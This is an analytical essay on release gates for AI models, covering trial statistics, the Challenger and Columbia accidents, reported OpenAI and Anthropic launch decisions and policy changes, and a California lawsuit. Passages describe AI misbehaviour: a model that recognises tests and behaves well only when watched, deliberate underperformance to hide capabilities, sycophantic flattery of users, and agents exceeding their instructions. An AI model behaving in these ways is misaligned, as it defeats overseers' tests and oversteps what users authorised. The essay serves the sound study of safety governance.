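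OpenAI has adopted fail-closed rules for training. After an alert that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI's guidelines from September go further, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. A new flaw that might invalidate the safety case for a run triggers a plan to pause all related runs. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. An automatic pause works even when the people who should respond are asleep.

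Failing closed can also cause harm. Zabolotnii mentions delayed medical care and denied services but did not measure these harms. They are likely to be smaller at a release gate than for an agent that is already operating.

### How many trials a limit needs

The pathogen test has a limit of 0.5 per cent. Suppose the company wants 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is lower. If failures are rare and the trials are independent, the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The expected number of failures, λ, is the number of trials multiplied by the true failure rate. The chance of exactly *k* failures is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!, so the chance of none is e^(−λ).

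A model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time will fail 3 times on average in 600 trials. Its chance of finishing them without a failure is e⁻³, or 5 per cent, and a worse model's chance is smaller. So if the company runs about 600 trials and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.5 per cent.

But this test would often block good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the limit, would fail 0.6 times on average in 600 trials. Its chance of failing at least once, and so being blocked, is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 per cent.

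A larger test can forgive a few failures. In 2,000 trials, a model exactly at the limit has 10 expected failures, and its chance of 4 or fewer is

e⁻¹⁰(1 + 10 + 10²/2 + 10³/6 + 10⁴/24) ≈ 2.9 per cent.

Allowing a fifth failure would raise this to 6.7 per cent, too high for 95 per cent confidence. The model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is now expected to fail only twice, and the test blocks it about 5 per cent of the time.

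| True failure rate | Blocked by 600 trials, no failures allowed | Blocked by 2,000 trials, up to 4 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.3% | 83% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 97% |

Even the larger test usually blocks a model with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, though that model meets the standard. Engineers who want to pass reliably need to aim for about 0.1 per cent. They should also investigate each failure that the test allows, since those are known faults.

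The chance of a false block grows with the number of blockers. If a model has a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent on each of ten independent tests of this size, it has a 42 per cent chance of failing at least one. A company with ten hard blockers of this kind therefore needs either to shorten its list or to use larger tests than a company with two.

The required number of trials grows quickly as the allowed failure rate falls. Srivastava calculates that showing a failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing that something happens less than once in a million trials would take about 3 million. No company can show by counting failures that a catastrophe is that unlikely. It can only measure how often a particular safeguard fails and argue separately about what would happen after a failure.

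A limit on the failure rate per attempt is also a poor measure of the risk from someone who keeps trying. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, a person who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore also needs to test whether its monitoring would find and ban that person before they succeed.

### A rule for retests

A model exactly at the limit passes the 2,000-trial test 2.9 per cent of the time. If the company can run the whole test five times and accept any pass, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.971⁵, or about 14 per cent, and the company can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

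Making each retest stricter is better than banning retests, because a good model sometimes fails through bad luck and the engineers then have nothing to fix. The retests should be strict enough that the chances of a wrong pass add up to no more than 5 per cent. A model at the limit has a 2.9 per cent chance of passing if up to 4 failures are allowed, 1.0 per cent if up to 3 are allowed, and 0.3 per cent if up to 2 are allowed.

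The company can therefore allow 4 failures on the first attempt, 3 on the second, and 2 on each of the third, fourth and fifth. The total chance of a wrong pass is then at most about 4.8 per cent, even if the engineers' repairs between attempts have no effect. A good model, with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing both of the first two attempts.

The company has to write down this schedule before the first run and use new test cases each time, since engineers may have trained the model on the old ones. It also has to count every run, including those after the model is renamed, because otherwise a team could get around the rule by changing the name. A team may not stop a run early because the results look good or extend it because they look bad.

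Some runs should be thrown out because the test itself was faulty. Zeloni and colleagues abandoned one of theirs after finding that different test cases shared the same identifier. A company can allow this if the fault is documented and it would have thrown out a passing run for the same reason.

### What more trials cannot fix

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If a team rewords each of 40 attacks 50 times, it has 2,000 test cases but may have little more information than the original 40 would give. An early version of Zabolotnii's study reported 280 cases, but most were near copies of one another, and he had to rebuild the set.

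The test cases also have to resemble the requests the model will receive after release. Suppose 5 per cent of real attempts to get help with a pathogen are in languages that the test leaves out, and the model fails to refuse 20 per cent of those. Those failures alone would bring the overall failure rate to 1 per cent, twice the limit, and the test would not detect them. A company can reduce this problem by drawing cases from real conversations with earlier versions, though people may use the new version differently.

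Mistakes in grading have a similar effect. If the grader overlooks one failure in four, a model with a true failure rate of 0.67 per cent will appear to be at the 0.5 per cent limit.

The hardest case is a model that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it would fail to refuse 2 per cent of the time in real use, but it recognises nine test cases in ten and refuses every one it recognises. Its measured failure rate is then 0.2 per cent, so it passes the 2,000-trial test 63 per cent of the time, although its real failure rate is four times the limit. A 20,000-trial test with its allowance set in the same way would be worse, because it would pass the model almost every time.

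A model that recognises an evaluation can also hide a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives an example in its lowest tier for loss of control: a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and "may subtly underperform when instructed". If a more capable model did this on the pathogen test without being prompted or instructed, its score could stay below the threshold, and the rule requiring strong safeguards would never apply. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule this out, which offers some protection.

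According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines also call for tracking whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. A company could count a trial as missing whenever the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and fail the gate if too few trials remain. That would not catch a model that recognises the test without saying so in its written reasoning. The company should therefore keep measuring the failure rate after release, starting with a small group of users, and treat the original pass as expired if the rate in real use exceeds the limit.

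## How deadlines defeat release gates

A company can choose its blockers well, run enough trials and limit its retests, and still release a faulty system because the launch date is close. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and all seven people on board died. NASA had a four-tier release gate and a written blocker on the booster seals, and the night before the launch, engineers had argued against it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned most of the people involved, and their testimony shows almost hour by hour how the gate failed.

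### Six waivers in a row

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. At every joint, a rubber O-ring kept the burning gas inside, with a second ring behind it as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. When gas began to burn the rings in flight, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable, the Rogers Commission found. By December 1982, tests had persuaded managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project for NASA, that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle.

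In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a joint near the nozzle of a shuttle booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it and had started on the second. Engineers had predicted that the first ring would lose at most 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall center, then placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, NASA's term for a blocker. By Marshall's definition, the constraint should have held until engineers fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not happen on the next flight.

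Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He testified that he also waived it for the following flight, Challenger's last, though the Commission found no record of that waiver. He understood the constraint to require him to present the latest damage at each readiness review and show that it was within past experience.

One manager had therefore imposed the blocker, judged the evidence and issued the waivers. He was fairly junior in the launch decision. Thiokol and the other contractors certified their parts at Level IV, and project managers such as Mulloy reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, chaired the final review at Level I. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

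The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who later wrote a book about the launch, examined the most controversial of these decisions for signs of misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that what she had taken for rule violations followed NASA's own rules. The Commission was not entirely consistent about this, citing a requirement to take launch constraints to Level II in one chapter but finding in another that no system required every level to consider them. Perhaps the requirement existed on paper but nobody enforced it.

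Repeated waivers came to seem normal because each safe return counted as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times, but by the formula that Srivastava uses for AI tests, 24 trials without a disaster show only that the chance of disaster on each trial is below about 12 per cent. Six flights show even less, since a seal with a 4 per cent chance of failing disastrously on each flight would survive all six 78 per cent of the time.

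Engineers also changed the standard as the damage grew. At first they defended a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches by showing that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches cut away, a margin of about 5 per cent. Later they found that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, and Mulloy spoke of a wide margin. But the prediction applied only to a ring that had already sealed, and the ring that caused the constraint had never sealed.

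The constraint also covered only the joint near the nozzle, but the leak that destroyed Challenger came from a joint between two cases. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the nozzle damage should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints. Mulloy replied that those joints already had a stronger leak check. A constraint that nobody could waive would have grounded the shuttle in the summer of 1985, but if engineers had fixed only the nozzle joint, the same accident might have happened later.

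In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the tracking system mistakenly marked the problem closed on 23 January, so nobody raised it in the reviews for Challenger. The dates only partly support this, because at the time of the top-level review on 15 January the system showed Thiokol's request for closure but did not yet show the problem as closed.

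### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. Gas had blown past them and left soot that Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, called black as coal. In tests later that year, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

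Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA in a teleconference that began at 8.45 that evening. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who managed its booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it, so at that point Thiokol's objection was enough to block the launch.

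Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. With a limit of 53°F, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. His objection was fairer than it sounds now. People who can make up a rule at the last moment to stop a launch can also make one up to allow it, and gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked.

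Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately with his colleagues in Utah, and they took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again, using sketches and photographs, until they realised nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

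Nobody at NASA issued a waiver that night, and Mulloy later told the Commission that he had not needed one because the launch broke no written criterion. The only obstacle was the contractor's recommendation, which the contractor withdrew. The managers had in effect reclassified the finding, so a ban on waivers would not have changed the outcome, but a temperature limit written months earlier might have. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said he expected such a limit to be in the launch criteria and would not have launched below it.

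The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said that Marshall's comments made little difference to his thinking, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Both may have been sincere, since Thiokol's managers could have recognized what Marshall wanted without being told.

### Who had to prove what

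Lund later explained why he changed his mind. In earlier reviews, Marshall had made Thiokol prove that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening he was trying to prove that they weren't, and he couldn't. He didn't notice the reversal until days later.

Feynman pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the launch that killed the crew. The engineers had evidence that the launch was dangerous, but the managers would have accepted only proof that it would end in disaster.

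When a test is small, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose the clinic agent may give medical advice in at most 1 conversation in 100, and the company has time to test 50. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be nearly 6 per cent, so the test can't prove that the agent meets the limit. But the testers would need three failures to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent exceeds it. With two or fewer, neither side can prove its case, and the company holds the release back if the launch team has to prove that the agent is safe but launches if the testers have to prove that it is dangerous.

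A deadline keeps tests small and leaves less time to study existing data. On 27 January 1986, the day before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. They left out the flights without damage, which the Rogers Commission included in its comparison after the accident.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with heat damage | Flights without |
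|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 0.3 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. But the analysis takes a few minutes by hand, and neither NASA nor Thiokol had done it in the year since the cold flight of January 1985.

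The reversed burden of proof is easy to spot in the minutes of a release meeting, where someone asks the tester to show that the fault will cause harm instead of asking the product manager to show that it won't.

### What reached the top

After an earlier call that afternoon, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, suggested telling Aldrich that Thiokol might recommend a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about bad weather in the part of the Atlantic where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy regarded the seals as a Level III matter that his own level had resolved.

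Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after his company had changed its recommendation. NASA's managers told him this was not his concern and they would pass on his comments as advice. At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a worry about the cold and that the engineers had settled it. Moore, Aldrich, Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if these officials had known all the facts. That conclusion is easier to reach after an accident, but Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor suggests that NASA's managers still took a plain "no" seriously.

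Any system of escalation tiers has a weakness, because a dispute moves up only while the people below consider it unresolved. A manager can keep it from reaching the next tier by persuading the objectors or wearing them down.

Findings also became weaker when people summarised them. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page briefing to the next review at Marshall. It warned that low temperatures made gas more likely to blow past a ring, though it described the condition as acceptable. By the time the subject reached Level I on 21 February, the 18 pages had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart gave the backup ring as a reason for accepting the risk, more than two years after NASA had officially stopped relying on it.

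This can happen without anyone lying. Each person who shortens a briefing cuts what seems settled, and once someone has concluded that the risk is acceptable, the reasons for worry look like details. Aldrich also found, when he went through the records, that Marshall's booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the anomaly reports that each project had to send him.

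NASA headquarters did get a full account once, in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole history of O-ring damage. They recommended faster work on a solution but also advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the details alone should have led headquarters to demand a repair before the next flight. Even a complete report can fail if it ends with the reassurance that a busy audience hopes to hear. The briefing also bypassed Aldrich's office.

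### How the last step loses its time

NASA wanted to fly the shuttle 24 times a year by 1990. It struggled to fly nine times in 1985 but scheduled 15 flights for 1986. The Commission wrote that the country's reliance on the shuttle for most of its launches created a "relentless pressure" to fly more often, in a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

The Rogers Commission described how delays spread through NASA's flight preparations before the Challenger accident. Many of the teams preparing a flight worked in sequence, so if one finished late, the next started late. Crew training came last and absorbed every delay. More than 20 per cent of major changes to a flight came in the last five months before launch, when extra staff could no longer make up the time. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that, had the accident not happened, somebody would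 soon have had to postpone a launch because the crew was not ready.

On 6 January 1986, three weeks before Challenger's launch, another shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned lift-off. Investigators named fatigue and shift work as major causes of the incident. Some contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more.

Safety testing often has the same place in an AI company's schedule that crew training had in NASA's. Suppose a project lasts 20 weeks, with the last four set aside for testing. If training the model takes three weeks longer than planned and the launch date stays the same, the delay is 15 per cent of the project's length, but the testers lose 75 per cent of their time without anyone having decided to test less. An auditor can detect this by comparing the number of days planned for testing with the number the testers had.

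Announcing the release date early adds to the pressure, because a delay then means disappointing customers and explaining why, rather than just an internal inconvenience. The harm that the fault would cause remains the same. NASA had already called off one Challenger launch attempt on 27 January because of high winds.

### Foam strikes and a delivery date

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that managers had come to treat the strikes as damage to repair between flights rather than as a danger to the flight.

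NASA reclassified the foam problem from a crew hazard to a maintenance job, so nobody had to solve it or sign off on it. This was reclassification on a larger scale than the reversal at Thiokol. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that NASA had tolerated the problem without enough engineering justification, and that the programme's own safety staff had kept quiet about it.

A few months before the accident, on flight STS-112, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank. Managers decided to keep flying. The CAIB linked this decision to their goal of completing Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on time. Unlike the launch window for a planet, that date could be moved. The investigators wrote only that the goal "encouraged" managers to continue, and the managers also sincerely believed that foam could not seriously damage a shuttle. While Columbia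 was in orbit, that belief and the need to keep to the schedule prevailed over engineers' worries about the damage.

The two motives may be impossible to separate, because a manager with a deadline has little reason to test a belief that lets her meet it.

### Launches at AI companies

The evidence about AI companies is much thinner and comes mostly from unnamed employees and the companies' own statements. No public inquiry like the Rogers Commission has questioned their managers.

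OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a date its leaders had set, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The report did not describe anyone overruling an adverse finding. If the employees are right, the gate failed when leaders set the schedule, before any finding could reach the company's safety advisers. One week leaves little time to follow up an odd result, and testers who have already been invited to a launch party know that everyone expects the model to pass.

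In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The team running the test bypassed the gate, so no tier had a finding to waive. Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but no public evidence ties the test to a particular deadline.

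In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. In May OpenAI said that its scored tests and trials with users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly wrong. It admitted that the people who approved the launch had been mistaken to trust the scores, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy. It promised to let such behaviour block future launches even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement. OpenAI did not blame a deadline, but as at Thiokol, people who sensed a problem and couldn't quantify it had lost the argument.

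The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, because automation speeds up existing tests, but testers still need time to think when they are looking for unknown problems. Here too, the schedule undermined the gate before anyone had a test result to dispute.

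Some companies have also released a model before publishing its model card, a document that describes the model's tests and limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. The tests may have been finished on time, but outsiders could not check them until many people were already using the model. If a company's rules apply in full only to final versions, calling a release experimental can also exempt it from some of them.

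### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office calls the Hugging Face break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

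*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) reports that Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. This accusation of haste comes from one party to a lawsuit. The reported claims concern how OpenAI developed and tested its models and what it told the public. None describes an executive waiving a particular finding to meet a launch date.

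If the state's account is correct, the decision to start the test was the one that needed a blocker. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's own reports that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number alone doesn't show whether a company that keeps testing after dozens of such incidents is getting used to them, as NASA got used to burned O-rings, or is finding and fixing a different fault each time.

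OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out his company over a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be at most $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The other remedies could cost far more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could create a rule that nobody inside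 OpenAI could waive.

### The release that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman was due to give the main speech at the company's annual developer conference the next day (Associated Press, 2026). Such a conference is an obvious occasion to present a new model, so OpenAI had a reason to go ahead with the release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on permissions and honesty, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also said the model was better than earlier ones at working through difficulty, which OpenAI wants, but that a more persistent model may also be more inclined to go beyond what the user allowed.

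An executive who wanted to launch could have used that trade-off to reclassify the finding, presenting the model's overreach as a necessary downside of its persistence. OpenAI did not do this, and its decision also fits the promise it made after the sycophancy episode to let bad behaviour block a launch.

People at OpenAI with the authority to release the model chose not to, at an inconvenient moment and without a hard blocker to stop them. This counts against the view that only a hard blocker can withstand a deadline. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns, so the warning evidently reached the people who could act on it.

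But some of the pressure that week favoured delay. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models days earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and visited government websites. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the day of the conference. Releasing a model known to exceed its authorisation could have been more embarrassing than having nothing new to present. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor were about to overtake it and the public were paying no attention.

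This case also doesn't show whether discretion works better than a hard blocker, because either could have produced the same result. Comparing them would require a case in which an executive's decision differed from what the rule required. OpenAI has not said what score would have met the bar or who made the final decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier model with similar results went on sale. The reports also differ on how final the decision was. The Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News reported that the company had chosen not to release the model.

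The public knows about this decision because the Wall Street Journal reported it. Most successes of this kind probably stay private, since a company that holds a model back for two weeks and fixes it has no reason to announce that the model was unsafe. A gate might stop 18 of 20 serious faults. If journalists learn of half the failures but only 5% of the successes, they will report about one of each, and the gate will seem to stop only about half the faults.

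A release gate's failure can also stay hidden. The six flights that followed Mulloy's waivers returned safely, and NASA's top managers learned of the waivers only after the seventh was lost.

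## Keeping a blocker from being waived, redefined or repealed

Mulloy kept the shuttle flying by repeatedly waiving a constraint, and the Rogers Commission could later count most of his waivers. If a company loosens the written limit instead, its product meets the rule and there are no waivers to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept the option of loosening their limits, and Anthropic has done so.

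### When a rival lowers the bar

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a section on "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds when other models already exist. It lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another developer has released a model with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the reduction publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

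The reasoning is sound up to a point, since a second source may add little if terrorists can already get help with a pathogen from a rival's model. But if OpenAI's refusals fail in 0.5 per cent of attempts and the rival's fail in 10 per cent, the third condition would let OpenAI's failure rate rise to 9 per cent. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Small increases also add up. If ten developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 2 per cent, and each considers that too little to matter, the total risk rises by 22 per cent.

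A rival's release can also affect a decision without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has no specific duty to announce that a rival's model changed that judgement.

### Two changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models above a certain level of danger. These include security against theft of the model's weights. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed this requirement to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the change might be a large reduction in security, since many employees could have such access.

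The old standard may have been unrealistic, because stopping a determined insider is very hard, and the public doesn't know whether Anthropic would have failed it. But if Anthropic would have failed, the amendment removed a blocker a week before launch without anyone having to sign a waiver.

In a second, larger change, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The change came in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

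Chris Painter of METR told Time that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The timing also weakens the argument, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023 and could have made it conditional from the start. Competition can make waiting more harmful, as the earlier example showed, but a pledge that lapses when a company has close rivals won't bind the company when it is most tempted to launch.

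### OpenAI's missing update

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework again before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later, it promised a new framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new framework does not seem to have appeared by 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, or by 3 September, when it released the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

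OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it broke no promise. Its rule about halting development of Critical models is firmer, but the 2025 framework doesn't define the standard that safeguards for those models must meet. It lists security practices and example safeguards only for High models. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that the rule did not apply before the formal rating, or that the new controls amounted to the missing standard. Without a defined standard, an outsider can't easily refute either argument.

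OpenAI did take the rating seriously. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier Sol model, and that other safeguards back up those refusals. But it gave no pass mark for the test, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would also have released Astra at 80 per cent. A firmer rule would have barred the release of any Critical model until a written Critical standard had been in force for 30 days.

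### Making rules slow to loosen

A company can prevent last-minute changes by delaying any loosening of a rule, say by 90 days, and by applying the old rule to any release already under review. The review should count as starting at the model's first test, not when someone files a release form. If models normally launch within 60 days of their first test, nobody who has seen a model's results can change the rule that applies to it. With a 90-day delay, Anthropic's narrower security standard would have taken effect in August 2025, and Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one.

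Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a waiting period. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, several senior people, including the general counsel and executive leadership, can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. The board's safety committee receives material updates "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval.

A waiting period cannot stop a company from loosening a rule if the company plans ahead. Anthropic could have announced its 2026 change three months earlier and ended up with the same policy. A team might also withdraw a model and resubmit it once the looser rule is in force. The old rule should therefore still apply to the model's weights and anything the company trains from them, even under a new name.

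Stricter rules need different treatment. Mulloy had a point when he objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. A company can let anyone propose a new limit during a review but treat it as an ordinary blocker for that release, so a senior tier can waive it openly. The limit would become a hard blocker only for later releases.

Publishing every change to a blocker helps outsiders notice when a company weakens it, particularly if the company shows the old and new wording side by side and rescores its last few releases under both. Readers can then see whether a "clarification" would have let through a model that failed under the old wording. OpenAI has 30 days after updating its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes, so it can launch a model under the new version before publishing them.

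Outsiders may also struggle to follow how a rule developed. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models and recommended clearer criteria for the preparedness thresholds. METR described OpenAI's response by citing differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR says the edit didn't change its conclusions, but readers lost one way to see what OpenAI had changed.

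Publication doesn't reveal a looser reading of a word such as "acceptable", and it deters changes only through embarrassment. Anthropic published its 2026 change and its reasons, drew criticism, and kept the change.

### Who signs

Amendments and releases should need approval from people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Removing bonuses isn't enough, because many AI staff own shares in their employer. If an approver holds $2 million in shares and a successful launch would raise the company's value by 5 per cent, voting no would cost her $100,000. A company can pay its approvers a fixed salary without shares, appoint them for several years and let only the board remove them.

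This makes it easier to refuse, but an approver may still want to please her colleagues. The company can also eliminate her job in a reorganisation without changing the rule. And she may be too cautious about findings that call for judgement, because she gains nothing from a launch and loses nothing by delaying it. That matters less for a hard blocker, where she only has to confirm that the test took place and the product passed.

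Software can require a signature before a model is released. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a signed release file that ties together a model's test results, unresolved findings, risk limits, approval, expiry date and plan for reverting to an earlier version. If someone alters the file after signing, the signature no longer matches. Requiring two signatures stops one executive from releasing a model alone, provided each signer keeps a separate key and no administrator can bypass the check. The software must also never accept signatures in place of a passed test, because two signers could then waive a hard blocker together.

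OpenAI already wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure around High models, and it wants a procedure for reversing those changes. But its framework lets one person decide to launch a High model.

The second signature adds less protection if the same boss can lean on both signers. Eslamimehr works out the effect for automated detectors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If two signers each wrongly approve a bad release 10 per cent of the time, independently, both approve it 1 per cent of the time. Now let γ be the chance that something makes both give way together, such as a threat from the chief executive. If their separate error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, the chance that a bad release gets both signatures is at most

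γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂.

When γ is 5 per cent, this is about 6 per cent. A third signer under the same boss would lower it only to 5.1 per cent. Replacing one of the two signers with somebody the chief executive can't dismiss would help more.

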